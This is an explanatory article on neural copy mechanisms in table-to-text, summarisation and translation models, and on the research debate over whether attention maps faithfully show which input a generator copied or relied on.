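# Attention maps as evidence of what a neural copy mechanism copies

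## How a copy mechanism works and what an attention map shows

A copy mechanism is a component of a neural text generator that reproduces words from the input, such as a name in a table or a date in a news article. Developers began adding them to summarisers, translation systems and table-to-text programs around 2015, because generators without them often got names and numbers wrong. Most copy mechanisms build on attention, a calculation that assigns a weight to every piece of the input each time the generator produces a word. An attention map is a plot of those weights. Researchers often include these maps in papers to show what a generator copied and from where, but they disagree about how far readers can trust them.

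### Why names and numbers are hard

Suppose a table-to-text program receives this invented row about a footballer:

| Player | Season | Goals | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilieva | 1978 | 21 | 21 |

A good output would be "Ilieva scored 21 goals in 1978." Each entry in the row is a cell, the unit of input to which attention assigns a weight. In translation and summarisation, where the input is running text, a cell is a single source word.

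A neural generator normally picks each output word from a fixed vocabulary. It computes a probability for every word in that vocabulary, which takes more computation as the vocabulary grows, so developers keep only the most frequent words and replace all the others with one placeholder for "unknown". *Table-to-Text* (Bao, Tang and colleagues, 2018) uses a vocabulary of 20,000 words. *Pointing the Unknown Words* (Gulcehre, Ahn and colleagues, 2016) keeps 30,000 words per language for English-to-French translation, from a collection with 134,831 distinct English words. Vocabularies like these would include common words such as "scored", "goals" and "in", but almost certainly not a name like "Ilieva".

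Gulcehre and colleagues separate two problems. The unknown-word problem concerns words missing from the list, which the generator cannot produce. The rare-word problem concerns words on the list that occur so seldom in the training data that the model never learns a good representation of them. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) reports both problems in summarisers trained on news articles. The baseline, which had no copy mechanism, printed two placeholders instead of the name Muhammadu Buhari. It also replaced "thwart", which was on its list, with "destabilize", and so wrongly described a plan to destabilise Nigeria's economy. Lengthening the list from 50,000 to 150,000 words did not help, as the baseline's score on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, fell from 31.33 to 30.49.

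### Encoder, decoder and attention

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced the form of attention that these copy mechanisms use. In their translation model, an encoder turns each input cell i into a vector h_i, a list of numbers that represents the cell. This encoder reads the sentence in both directions, so h_i also carries some content from the neighbouring words. A decoder produces the output one word at a time and keeps a state s, another vector, which reflects the words produced so far. Earlier systems compressed the whole input into one fixed-length vector, and their translations got much worse as sentences got longer. With attention, the decoder can use all the h_i at every step.

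A small neural network, trained together with the rest of the model, first gives each cell a score e_i for how well its vector matches the decoder's state:

e_i = score(s, h_i)

A function called the softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1:

a_i = exp(e_i) / Σ_j exp(e_j)

Finally the model averages the cell vectors, using those weights, to get the context vector:

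c = Σ_i a_i h_i

After writing "Ilieva scored", the program has to produce the next word. If the scores for the player, season, goals and age cells are 0, 1, 3 and 2, their exponentials are about 1.00, 2.72, 20.09 and 7.39. Dividing each by the total of 31.19 gives attention weights of 0.03, 0.09, 0.64 and 0.24. The context vector is therefore mostly the goals vector, with a good deal of the age vector mixed in.

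The decoder combines the context vector with its state and computes a probability for every word in the vocabulary. This is not yet copying, because the decoder has to recover the number 21 from a blend of vectors, as one vocabulary word among thousands. A cell can also get a high weight when the output word appears nowhere in the input. In an example from See and colleagues, a summariser attends to "victorious" and "win" to produce "beat".

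Gu, Lu and colleagues (2016) showed in *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* that ordinary attention copies poorly. They had models transform strings of symbols according to fixed rules, some of which required copying a random stretch of up to 15 symbols. When the stretch had to appear once in the output, a model with ordinary attention got the whole string right in 69.4% of tests, and their copying model, CopyNet, did so in 93.7%. When the stretch had to appear twice, the figures were 22.3% and 98.3%.

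### Pointer networks and the copy gate

Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015), in *Pointer Networks*, found a more direct use for the weights. They were training networks on geometry problems such as the convex hull, where the input is a set of points and the answer is the list of points on its outer boundary. The output can only ever be a choice among the inputs. While inspecting a model with ordinary attention, they noticed that its weights already concentrated on the correct input point. So they dropped the context vector and made the weights themselves the output:

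P(the output is cell i) = a_i

On sets of 50 points, accuracy rose from 38.9% with ordinary attention to 72.6% with a pointer network. The attention map of a pure pointer network is a plot of its output probabilities, so there is no dispute about what it shows at that final step.

The change is small in code but alters what a weight means. As *A Structural Model for Contextual Code Changes* (2020) points out, each pointing step has a label, the cell that the network should have picked. Ordinary attention weights usually have no correct value, since the model only uses them to compute a later prediction. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio described their weights as the probability that an output word translates a given source word, but their training objective rewarded correct translations and had no term for correct weights.

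A pure pointer network cannot write "scored", because no cell holds that word. Generators of ordinary prose therefore mix the two methods:

P(w) = (1 − g) · P_vocab(w) + g · (sum of a_i over the cells i that hold w)

Here P_vocab is the distribution over the fixed vocabulary, and g is the copy gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes at each step. In the summariser of See and colleagues, the gate depends on the context vector, the decoder state and the previous word. (They use the probability of generating, p_gen, so g is 1 − p_gen.) The first term is the probability of generating the word w from the vocabulary, and the second is the probability of copying it from the input. Each term is zero if w is missing from that source.

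To continue the example, let g be 0.8. Suppose the vocabulary contains "21" and "many" but not "1978" or "Ilieva", and that P_vocab at this step is 0.05 for "21" and 0.40 for "many".

| Next word | Vocabulary route | Copy route | P(w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 | 0.8 × (0.64 + 0.24) = 0.704 | 0.714 |
| many | 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.080 | 0 | 0.080 |
| 1978 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.072 | 0.072 |
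| Ilieva | 0 | 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024 | 0.024 |
| all other words | 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.110 | 0 | 0.110 |

The program prints "21", which has a probability of 0.714. Of that, 0.512 comes from the goals cell, 0.192 from the age cell, which also holds 21, and 0.010 from the vocabulary. If the gate is lowered to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the probability of "21" falls to 0.133, that of "many" rises to 0.36, and the program prints "many". The attention map is the same in both cases because the attention weights have not changed.

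### Three designs, and what the usual map plots in each

The formula does not specify where the weights in the copy route come from. The summariser of See, Liu and Manning uses its ordinary attention weights both to build the context vector and as the copy distribution. See, Liu and Manning reasoned that the two purposes were similar enough for one distribution to serve both. The copy mechanism adds only 1,153 parameters to a model of about 21.5 million. The usual attention map for this design therefore plots the copy distribution, though without the gate. The table-to-text model of Bao and colleagues reuses its attention weights in the same way.

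Training in this design rewards a high probability for the correct next word, whether that probability comes from copying or generating. The training data doesn't label which route to use at each step or which cell to copy from. Since the formula adds up the weights of all cells that hold the word, the copy route gives the same probability whether the weight is on the goals cell or the age cell. See and colleagues chose to add the weights because they had observed that their model often copied a word while attending to several occurrences of it.

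CopyNet works differently. It computes a score for every vocabulary word and a separate copy score for every cell, and passes all of them through one shared softmax:

P(w) = [exp(vocabulary score of w) + sum of exp(copy score of i) over the cells i that hold w] / Z

where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the scores on both sides. There is no explicit gate. One can still work out an equivalent of g, as the share of Z that comes from copy scores, but it moves whenever any single score moves, because cells and vocabulary words compete directly. Gu and colleagues see this as more flexible than a gate. See, Liu and Manning preferred an explicit gate because it can raise or lower the probability of all copied words together.

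CopyNet also has ordinary attention, with its own scoring function, which it uses only to build a context vector. Another set of weights, the "selective read", feeds the encoder's vector for the word just copied back into the decoder, which helps it continue to the next word in the source. A standard attention map of CopyNet therefore does not show the copy distribution, and evidence of copying has to come from a plot of the copy mode's activations, such as the heat map by Gu and colleagues. In that heat map, copying dominates while the decoder moves through the repeated stretch, and generation takes over afterwards.

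In the model of Gulcehre and colleagues, the switch learns from labels that mark each output word in the training data as either a vocabulary word or a pointer to a particular place in the input. If the input contains the word more than once, the label in the summarisation data points to the first occurrence. At test time the model multiplies each vocabulary probability by the switch's probability of generating and each location's probability by that of pointing, then takes the single highest product instead of adding the two routes together. In the example above, the candidates would be the goals cell at 0.512, the age cell at 0.192 and "many" at 0.080, so the result would still be "21". But the two rules can give different results. If two cells holding the same word had 0.2 each and some other vocabulary word had 0.3, the mixture would print the word in the cells, which totals 0.4, and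 the switch would print the vocabulary word.

Gulcehre and colleagues leave open where this model's location probabilities come from. They can come from the model's existing attention weights, the version Shi et al. (2018) describe in their survey, *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, and then the usual attention map plots the copy distribution. They can also come from a separate pointer network, and then the map leaves them out. Even with shared weights, the map relates to copying only at the steps where the model points, which can be very few. The summarisation data that used pointers for unknown words had 2.7 pointers per 100 training examples, so at almost every step the weights only built the context vector.

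A pointer can select a word that is not copied literally. In the translation experiments, when a French word outside the vocabulary had no exact match in the English sentence, the training label could point to an English word that a dictionary listed as its translation.

### How to read a map

An attention map is a grid with the input cells along one axis and the output words along the other. The shade of each square shows the weight of one cell at one step. Shading conventions vary. In the translation maps of Bahdanau and colleagues, white means a weight of 1 and black means 0, while in the table-to-text map of Bao and colleagues, darker squares mean higher weights.

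An attention map is most naturally read one output word at a time. In one of the translation maps, "zone" in "zone économique européenne" lines up with "Area" in "European Economic Area", and the high weights then move backwards through the English phrase as the French one continues. In another, the weight for the French article "l'" falls on both "the" and "man". Bahdanau and colleagues explain that the model needs the noun to choose among "le", "la", "les" and "l'". Here "man" receives weight because it helps determine the output, even though "l'" is not a copy or translation of it.

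Because the weights at each step sum to 1, some cell always looks important, even when the program is writing a word like "in" that it could produce without the table. A weight of 0.64 on the goals cell means that the cell received 64% of the attention at that step, not that it accounts for 64% of the output word, and the same weight can matter more at one step than at another. In a model that reuses its attention weights for copying, multiplying each weight by the gate at that step would give each cell's contribution through the copy route, but the standard plot leaves out the gate.

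### Faithful and plausible explanations

An attention map shown with a generated sentence serves as an explanation, and researchers judge explanations by two standards that are easy to confuse. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. A map that highlights the goals cell under "21" is plausible because a person would have looked there. Whether it is faithful depends on what happened inside the model. The arithmetic above answers that question only for the last stage of the calculation, where the goals cell supplied 0.512 of the 0.714. It doesn't show how the goals cell got a score of 3 or what the encoder had put into its vector.

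An explanation can be useful to people and still have no connection to the model's workings. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the system reached those answers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They treat a heat map, even one taken from inside the model, as a claim about which parts of the input mattered, to be tested like any other claim. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, and ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is, which might differ between tasks or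 even between single inputs.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting the highlighted words and checking whether the model becomes less confident. These tests depend on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Sun also compared highlighting methods and found a tension between faithfulness on the deletion test and agreement with the words that human annotators had marked, particularly for methods that highlight pairs of phrases.

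Researchers take three main views of how far an attention map can serve as a faithful account:

- The map records copying: Bao and colleagues read theirs this way, as showing the probability that each table cell is copied at each step.
- Attention does not explain predictions: Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argue this on the ground that very different weights often produce nearly the same output.
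- The answer depends on the task and the architecture: Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, hold that attention weights can be informative in translation and in tasks that compare two texts, but not in the classification of a single text.

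## The case for reading the map as a record of copying

The view that an attention map records copying grew out of machine translation, where researchers first read the weights as word alignments. A word alignment links each word of a translation to the source word or words it translates. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio plotted the weights for four sentences, three of them drawn at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words. The high weights mostly ran along the diagonal and left it where French and English order adjectives and nouns differently. They concluded from these four plots and an improvement in translation quality that the model could correctly align each word with the relevant source words.

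Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, noted that nobody had yet assessed such alignments as a whole. They took 508 English-German sentence pairs with reference alignments, forced their models to produce the reference translations, and linked each German word to the English word with the highest weight. They measured the links by alignment error rate, which is 0 when they match the reference perfectly. Their models scored between 0.34 and 0.39, nearly as good as the 0.32 scored by the Berkeley Aligner, a program built for this task, though both were far from perfect.

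Luong and colleagues also used the weights to repair translations that contained a placeholder for an unknown word. They used the weights to find the corresponding source word, then used that word to fill the gap. This raised the score on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human translation, by 1.9 points from English to German and by 2.1 in the other direction. One model computed its weights without comparing the decoder's state to the source words. It had the worst alignment error rate, 0.39, and gained only 1.2 points, as one would expect if the repair depends on good alignments.

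For most of their models, Luong, Pham and Manning matched the attention weights at each step with the word the decoder had just written, not the word it was about to write. A map of such a model with the usual labels would be off by one word.

### Why the argument is stronger for copy models

In a translation model, the weights affect the next word only through the context vector. In a copy model that reuses them for copying, each weight is also a factor in the probability of the copied word. Suppose that a word w is missing from the vocabulary and that only cell i holds it. The mixture formula then reduces to

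P(w) = g · a_i

Since the copy gate g is at most 1, the weight a_i is at least as large as P(w). If the model gives a name a probability of 0.7, the cell holding that name must have a weight of at least 0.7 and no other cell can have more than 0.3, so the map has to highlight the right cell. This isn't guaranteed in a translation model, which could in principle produce "zone" with most of its attention on some other word.

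This is the best argument for treating the map as a record, because it rests on the model's arithmetic rather than on whether the plot looks sensible. It applies to rare names and numbers, but not to words that are also in the vocabulary or appear in several cells.

### How Bao and colleagues built and read their model

The table-to-text model of Bao and colleagues, which describes one table row in one sentence, suits this reading particularly well. They trained and tested it on three datasets, including their own WikiTableText, for which annotators wrote 13,318 sentences about rows from 4,962 Wikipedia tables.

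The encoder computes one vector per column. It joins the embedding of the cell (a learned vector that represents its content) to the embedding of the column header, and passes the result through a single layer:

h_i = tanh(W [cell_i ; header_i] + b)

The table's caption counts as an extra cell. Nothing from the other columns enters h_i, so a weight on the goals column of the footballer's row could only bring in "21" and "Goals". With a bidirectional encoder, a high weight on one position may also bring in information about its neighbours. This model therefore avoids one common reason for doubting a map, although we still can't tell from the weight whether the information came from the cell or its header.

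The columns do mix in the decoder. Its initial state is the average of all the column vectors, which makes the order of the columns irrelevant, and this average stays available at every later step. The score of a column also depends on where the model attended before:

e_i at step t = z(s_t, h_i, c_{t−1})

Here z is a learned function, s_t is the decoder's state and c_{t−1} is the context vector from the previous step. Bao and colleagues included the previous context vector because a sentence rarely uses a cell twice, and they wanted the model to learn not to reuse columns. A weight in this model therefore depends on the sentence so far as well as on what the column contains. The model still sometimes reused a column, as in the output "earl w. bascom won the grand marshal in the grand marshal in 1984".

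Bao and colleagues published a map for one generated sentence, "abe forsythe acted as ned kelly in the ned in 2003". The human-written reference is the same except that it has "movie ned" instead of "the ned". The model copied "abe forsythe" at step 1, "ned kelly" at step 4, "ned" at step 7 and "2003" at step 9, and each time the copied cell had the highest weight in the map. Bao and colleagues took this as a sign that the model can properly copy rare words from a table. At step 2, however, a cell had a high weight even though the model generated "acted" from its vocabulary.

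Of the four matches, those for the names follow largely from the formula. For the same row, a version of the model with no copy mechanism printed placeholders instead of names, so the names were probably missing from the vocabulary. If so, the full model could output them only by copying, which requires a high weight on their cells. That version printed the year, "2003", correctly, however, so the word was in the vocabulary, and the full model could have produced it at step 9 with its attention elsewhere. The match at step 9 shows that the model had learned to attend to the right column, but it is weaker evidence that the word came from there.

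The map also covers only one sentence, which Bao and colleagues selected. They don't report how often the highest weight falls on the copied cell across the 2,000 test rows, and readers would need that figure to trust maps of other sentences.

### What the scores with and without copying show

Bao and colleagues get their main quantitative evidence by removing the copy mechanism and measuring BLEU-4, which counts the sequences of up to four words that an output shares with a human-written sentence. Higher scores are better.

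| Dataset | Task | With copying | Without copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTableText | Describe a table row | 37.90 | 5.41 |
| WikiBio | Write the first sentence of a biography | 40.26 | 36.88 |
| SimpleQuestions | Turn a stored fact into a question | 38.85 | 14.70 |

Copying makes a large difference on WikiTableText, where sentences average 13.9 words and many are rare names and numbers. It makes only a small difference on WikiBio. Bao and colleagues attribute this to WikiBio's longer sentences, which average 26.1 words, so rare words make up less of the score.

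They also tried a baseline that fills each placeholder with a randomly selected cell. It scored 12.01 on WikiTableText, while the learned mechanism scored 37.90. So the model must often choose a suitable cell rather than just any cell. This result comes closer than any other in the paper to testing the weights.

The test is still indirect, because BLEU compares the output with a reference sentence without using the map. If two cells both contain "21", copying from either gives the same score. The score also depends on the rest of the sentence, including the wording around the gaps. These results show that the model needs to copy and usually copies something useful, but not that the darkest square in a given map marks the cell that supplied the word.

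### Tracing errors

If the map does record copying, it should help developers find out why an output is wrong. In a sample of 100 validation examples, Bao and colleagues found the sentence "new zealand was the winner of 1-1 in 2011". The model had copied "1-1" from a column headed "Matched_Won" when it should have named the Freedom Cup, which was in the caption. They attributed the error to a poor understanding of what the columns mean, which suggests improving how the encoder represents headers. A fault in the vocabulary or the gate would need a different repair.

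Bao and colleagues identified the column from the output text and showed no map for this case. They didn't need one, since "1-1" is a distinctive string. A map would be more useful where a value occurs in several columns, as with the footballer who scored 21 goals at the age of 21, because you can't tell from the text which cell the model used.

In *SAN-T2T*, Ding and Xu (2023) used an attention map to trace an error. In a biography of the painter John Uzzell Edwards, their baseline model wrote "pure and pure" and left out that he was a Welsh painter. The map linked the repetition to the infobox field "movement", which contained "pure painting". A developer could conclude that the model had returned to a field it had already used.

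Some errors do not show up in an attention map. Another output in the sample of Bao and colleagues reads "nicholas rowe (actor) released girl on a cycle in 2003". The actor, film and year are correct, so a map with high weights on those three cells would look perfect. The error is the verb "released", because Rowe acted in the film.

### Scoring how well the source supports a word

Attention can be used more systematically to flag words that the table doesn't support. Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019), in *Sticking to the Facts*, give the example of Frank Lino, whose infobox lists his name, birth date, birthplace and the caption "FBI surveillance photo". A summariser-style model with a copy mechanism called him a criminal defense attorney. Tian and colleagues suspected that such errors occur when a model writes a content word because it sounds fluent, without attending to the source.

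Ordinary attention can't reveal this, since the weights sum to 1 even when no cell is relevant. Tian and colleagues therefore added 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

a_i = exp(e_i) / (1 + Σ_j exp(e_j))

If each of four cells has a score of −3, the ordinary softmax gives every cell a weight of 0.25. The modified version gives each about 0.04, so the model can attend to almost nothing. Tian and colleagues also kept source information out of the decoder's recurrent state s, so that all such information reaches the next word through the context vector c. The decoder predicts the word from the sum v = c + s, and the attention score A measures how much c contributes to it:

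A = ‖c‖ / ½(‖c‖ + ‖s‖ + ‖v‖)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. A is 0 when c is zero and 1 when s is zero. In a model with a copy gate, the measure becomes (1 − g) · A + g, which counts copying as full use of the source.

A low A isn't always a bad sign, because words like "is" and "born" need no support from a table. Tian and colleagues handled these with a second language model, which they trained to learn sentence templates without facts about particular people. If it gives the word a probability P_B, the confidence score is

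C = A + (1 − A) · P_B

They observed values of A between 0.6 and 0.9 for supported words, and between 0.2 and 0.5 for both template words and unsupported ones. Here is how the score separates the three kinds, with invented numbers in those ranges:

| Word | A | P_B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Brooklyn", from the table | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| "is", part of a template | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| "attorney", unsupported | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

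During training, the model learned mainly from words with high confidence. Human raters then judged 500 outputs per model on WikiBio and found 86.8% of its sentences fully supported by the table or the reference, compared with 79.6% for the same kind of copy model without the confidence method. Its sentences were also shorter, at 17.0 words instead of 19.1, and covered slightly less of the table.

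Only part of this improvement came from attention. The full method raised precision from 77.59 to 79.52 on an automatic measure of how much of the output the table or reference supports. When Tian and colleagues replaced the attention-based confidence score with the model's ordinary word probability and kept the rest of the method, precision was 78.77. By that comparison, more than half of the gain didn't depend on that score.

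Tian and colleagues also ran an intervention on a related model. They set all the encoded source vectors to zero at random steps and counted how many outputs changed. Outputs changed more often in the model with confidence training than in its baseline, so it depended more on the source. But most of the changes were hard for a person to notice, and because the test removed the whole source at once, it can't identify which cell the model copied. The confidence score can't either, since it would be high even if the model copied Lino's birthplace where his name should be.

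### Most table-to-text papers display their maps without testing them

Published maps of table-to-text models usually show one or two favourable examples. *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain* (2016), which introduced the WikiBio dataset, has a map for Nellie Wong's infobox in which attention moves from the first word of the name to the second, and from the birth date to the occupation. *Table-to-text Generation by Structure-aware Seq2seq Learning* (2017) has one for Frédéric Fonteyne, with the comment that his name, birth date, nationality and occupation refer properly to the related table content.

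One good example is weak evidence of how often a model gets things right. Tian and colleagues had raters judge this structure-aware model's sentences and found that 66.4% were fully supported, the lowest share of the eight systems they compared. The map for Fonteyne may still be right, because a model can attend correctly in one biography and invent facts in the next, or attend correctly when generating some words of a sentence and invent the others.

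Ding and Xu similarly present the map for Edwards as a comparison of two models on one infobox. But their design makes the map exact at some steps. Their program has no copy gate. Whenever it produces a placeholder, it inserts the table word with the highest weight, so the darkest square at those steps marks the copied word by definition. At every other step the word comes from the vocabulary, and the darkest square need not match it.

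Roberti, Bonetta and colleagues (2019), in *Copy Mechanism and Tailored Training for Character-based Data-to-text Generation*, went further by plotting the copy gate beneath the attention map. Their model writes one character at a time. On a dataset with only 19 restaurant names, it often copied just the first character of a value and generated the rest. On a modified dataset, whose test names never occurred in training, it copied whole names such as "Harley Davidson". The attention followed a diagonal through the input both in these names and in "customer rating", where the model generated most of the characters, so the attention map alone would not have distinguished copying from generation.

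This model has an offset too. Roberti and colleagues found that it had trouble focusing on the first letter of a value and focused more easily on the bracket or space before it. So they shifted the weights one position to the right before using them to copy, which means that a high weight on an opening bracket leads the model to copy the letter after it. They interpreted both plots by eye and didn't measure how often the pattern held. Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2020), in *The Natural Language Generation Pipeline, Neural Text Generation and Explainability*, likewise recommend inspecting the gate, which they expect to partly explain how a model chooses its words.

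Juraska and Walker (2021), in *Attention Is Indeed All You Need*, tested attention in T5 and BART, two pretrained transformers whose decoders attend to the input but have no separate copy gate. Their method uses the attention weights to infer which table entries a sentence mentions. It generates ten candidate sentences, counts the entries that seem to be missing or wrong in each, and picks the candidate with the fewest. This selection would not reduce errors if the weights had no connection with what the model wrote.

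On E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions, the method reduced the share of entries that the small T5 model missed, repeated or got wrong from 2.85% to 0.04%. Hand-written rules for spotting such errors, used to select among candidates in the same way, reduced it to 0.02%. Juraska and Walker had tuned the method only on a dataset about video games, where errors fell from 0.95% to 0.49%. On MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues in several domains, errors fell from 1.06% to 0.60%.

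The method doesn't read a raw attention map, however. It combines three signals from different layers, each with its own threshold:

- **Word-for-word mentions:** a weight above 0.9 in the first layer counts as a certain mention.
- **Paraphrases:** a weight above 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the model, in the average of the lower half of the layers counts as a tentative mention. This catches cases such as "distasteful" for a rating of "poor".
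- **Omissions:** if an entry still has a weight above 0.1, averaged over all layers, when the model is about to end the sentence, the method cancels a tentative mention of it.

Juraska and Walker left the upper layers out of the second signal because those layers often spread attention over several entries that could come next, including ones the model then doesn't mention. The method also occasionally has trouble with yes-or-no entries, such as whether a game runs on Linux, because the model often gives their values little attention. And it can't detect invented content that has no counterpart in the input.

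The first signal also comes later than a record of copying would. In one example, the input word "third" receives an extremely high weight when the model has just written "third" and is choosing the next word, "person". The weight reliably marks a word the model has used, but it appears one step too late to have produced that word.

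## The case that attention does not explain predictions, and the replies

The sceptical view rests on experiments in which researchers changed the attention weights and found that the output often stayed the same. Most of these experiments used classifiers, which label a text, for example marking a film review as "positive" or "negative", and none used a model with a copy mechanism.

A classifier with attention uses its attention weights to average the word vectors h_i into a single context vector for the whole text, and a final layer turns that vector into a probability for each label. It has no copy route, so the attention weights can affect the output only through the context vector.

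### Attention compared with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace trained models on seven two-way classification datasets, including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. They also covered question answering and natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions.

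They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, words with high weights should also matter by other measures. They used the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input, and leave-one-out, which measures how far the output moves when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. At a tau of 0.4, two rankings agree on the order of 70% of word pairs.

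With the LSTM encoder, the average tau between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets, and between attention and leave-one-out from 0.05 to 0.44. With a simpler encoder that processes each word on its own, the gradient figures rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This suggests that the weak correlations come more from the encoder than from attention. The weight on a word is a weight on its hidden state h_i, which in an LSTM may contain content from elsewhere in the text.

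Jain and Wallace acknowledged that Kendall's tau counts the order of all words equally, so hundreds of unimportant words can hide agreement about the few important ones. They answered that gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, on every dataset but one. But the choice of measure does matter. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) used Pearson correlation, which gives more influence to large weights. For an ordinary LSTM, it reported a correlation between attention and gradients of 0.80 on IMDb, a set of film reviews, where Jain and Wallace had reported a tau of 0.37. The Pearson correlation was only 0.19 on a dataset of paired questions.

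The best-known reply to the sceptics came from Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found this first experiment convincing but criticised the next two.

### Changing the weights of a trained model

Jain and Wallace next tried counterfactual attention, replacing the model's attention weights while keeping the vectors h_i fixed. First they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the model put much of its attention on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling changed that probability by a median of 0.006. Many texts across the datasets showed similarly small changes, even when one word had a very high weight.

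Then they searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the output by at most 0.01 in classification, or 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts the search found weights with a divergence close to 0.69. In the film review, it found weights that favoured "was" over "waste" and still gave a probability of 0.01.

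Judging by the original map, the model appears to have based its prediction on "waste", but judging by the alternative map, it appears to have used "was". In their uniqueness argument, Jain and Wallace reasoned that both words cannot be responsible, so neither map is good evidence that the model made its prediction because of the highlighted word.

The main exception was a dataset of discharge summaries from which the model had to detect diabetes. For patients with the disease, changing the attention weights did change the output. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few words in these summaries are such reliable signs of diabetes that the prediction fails without attention to them.

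Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that the model would not produce weights found in this way. A model computes its weights from the vectors h_i, using parameters trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights for each text separately, without computing them from the vectors. They had not shown that any single model would attend to "was" in this review and to similarly odd words in the others. Jain and Wallace had conceded part of this, noting that their weights might be unlikely under the model's own attention component.

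The search also had many combinations of weights that would give the same result, because an average IMDb review has 179 tokens (words or punctuation marks) and the classifier reduces their vectors to a single number. Shuffling had much more effect in question answering on CNN news articles, where there are many possible answers. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that in the published question-answering examples, the search had only moved the attention to another occurrence of the correct answer. In the footballer's row, this would be like moving weight from the goals cell to the age cell, which also holds 21.

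### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own and ran them on LSTM classifiers for six of the same datasets.

**Uniform weights.** They trained a second model whose attention weights were fixed and all equal. If this model does as well as the original, the task doesn't need attention, and they consider it a poor test of whether attention explains anything. On two news datasets, AG News and 20 Newsgroups, the models differed by less than 0.01 in F1, a score that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, so they dropped both datasets. They kept SST, a set of short film reviews, as a borderline case.

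Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight more copies of the model from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary from that alone. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients are less remarkable.

"Attention is not not Explanation" freezes the attention weights from a trained LSTM and uses them in a simpler diagnostic model that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help another model.

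"Attention is not not Explanation" trains a new model, the adversary, to match the original model's predictions while making its attention as different as possible from the original's. Unlike the earlier search, this training has to find one set of parameters that works for every text. The paper then tries the adversary's attention weights in the diagnostic model too.

The second and third columns of the table show F1 scores for the first test. The table also shows F1 scores for the diagnostic model with three kinds of frozen weights.

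| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, uniform weights | Diagnostic, LSTM's weights | Diagnostic, uniform weights | Diagnostic, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.404 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.932 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.812 | 0.592 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – |
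| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – |

The evidence for attention was strongest on Diabetes and IMDb, where the LSTM scored lower without its attention weights, and those weights helped the diagnostic model far more than the adversary's did. On Anemia, where the task is to tell chronic from acute anaemia, the adversary's weights worked just as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the large share of positive examples and to a few telltale words that even the adversary had to attend to.

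The results from the trained adversary partly supported the sceptics. On all four remaining datasets, it reached an average divergence of at least 0.4 from the original weights with almost no loss in F1. On IMDb it reached 0.615, not far below the maximum, with an F1 of 0.905. The diabetes dataset was the only one where predictions clearly got worse as the attention moved away from the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can be manipulated, but much less easily than the text-by-text search had suggested. In a review containing the words "brilliant and moving performances", that search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still had to spread the weight over several.

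Three of the tests are open to criticism. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, argue that an adversarial model trained to copy the original model's predictions, including its mistakes, will tend to rely on the same patterns and therefore have similar attention. They add that without knowing which words are relevant, nobody can tell whether very different attention weights are a bad explanation or a second good one.

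Their results also suggest that the uniform test shows whether a task needs attention, but not whether a given model uses it. When they put uniform weights into models already trained with attention, F1 fell by 9.8 points on 20 Newsgroups and to zero on Diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter's models, trained with uniform weights from the start, had lost less than one point on 20 Newsgroups and scored 0.706 on Diabetes. A model trained with attention may come to depend on it even when another model can learn the same task without it.

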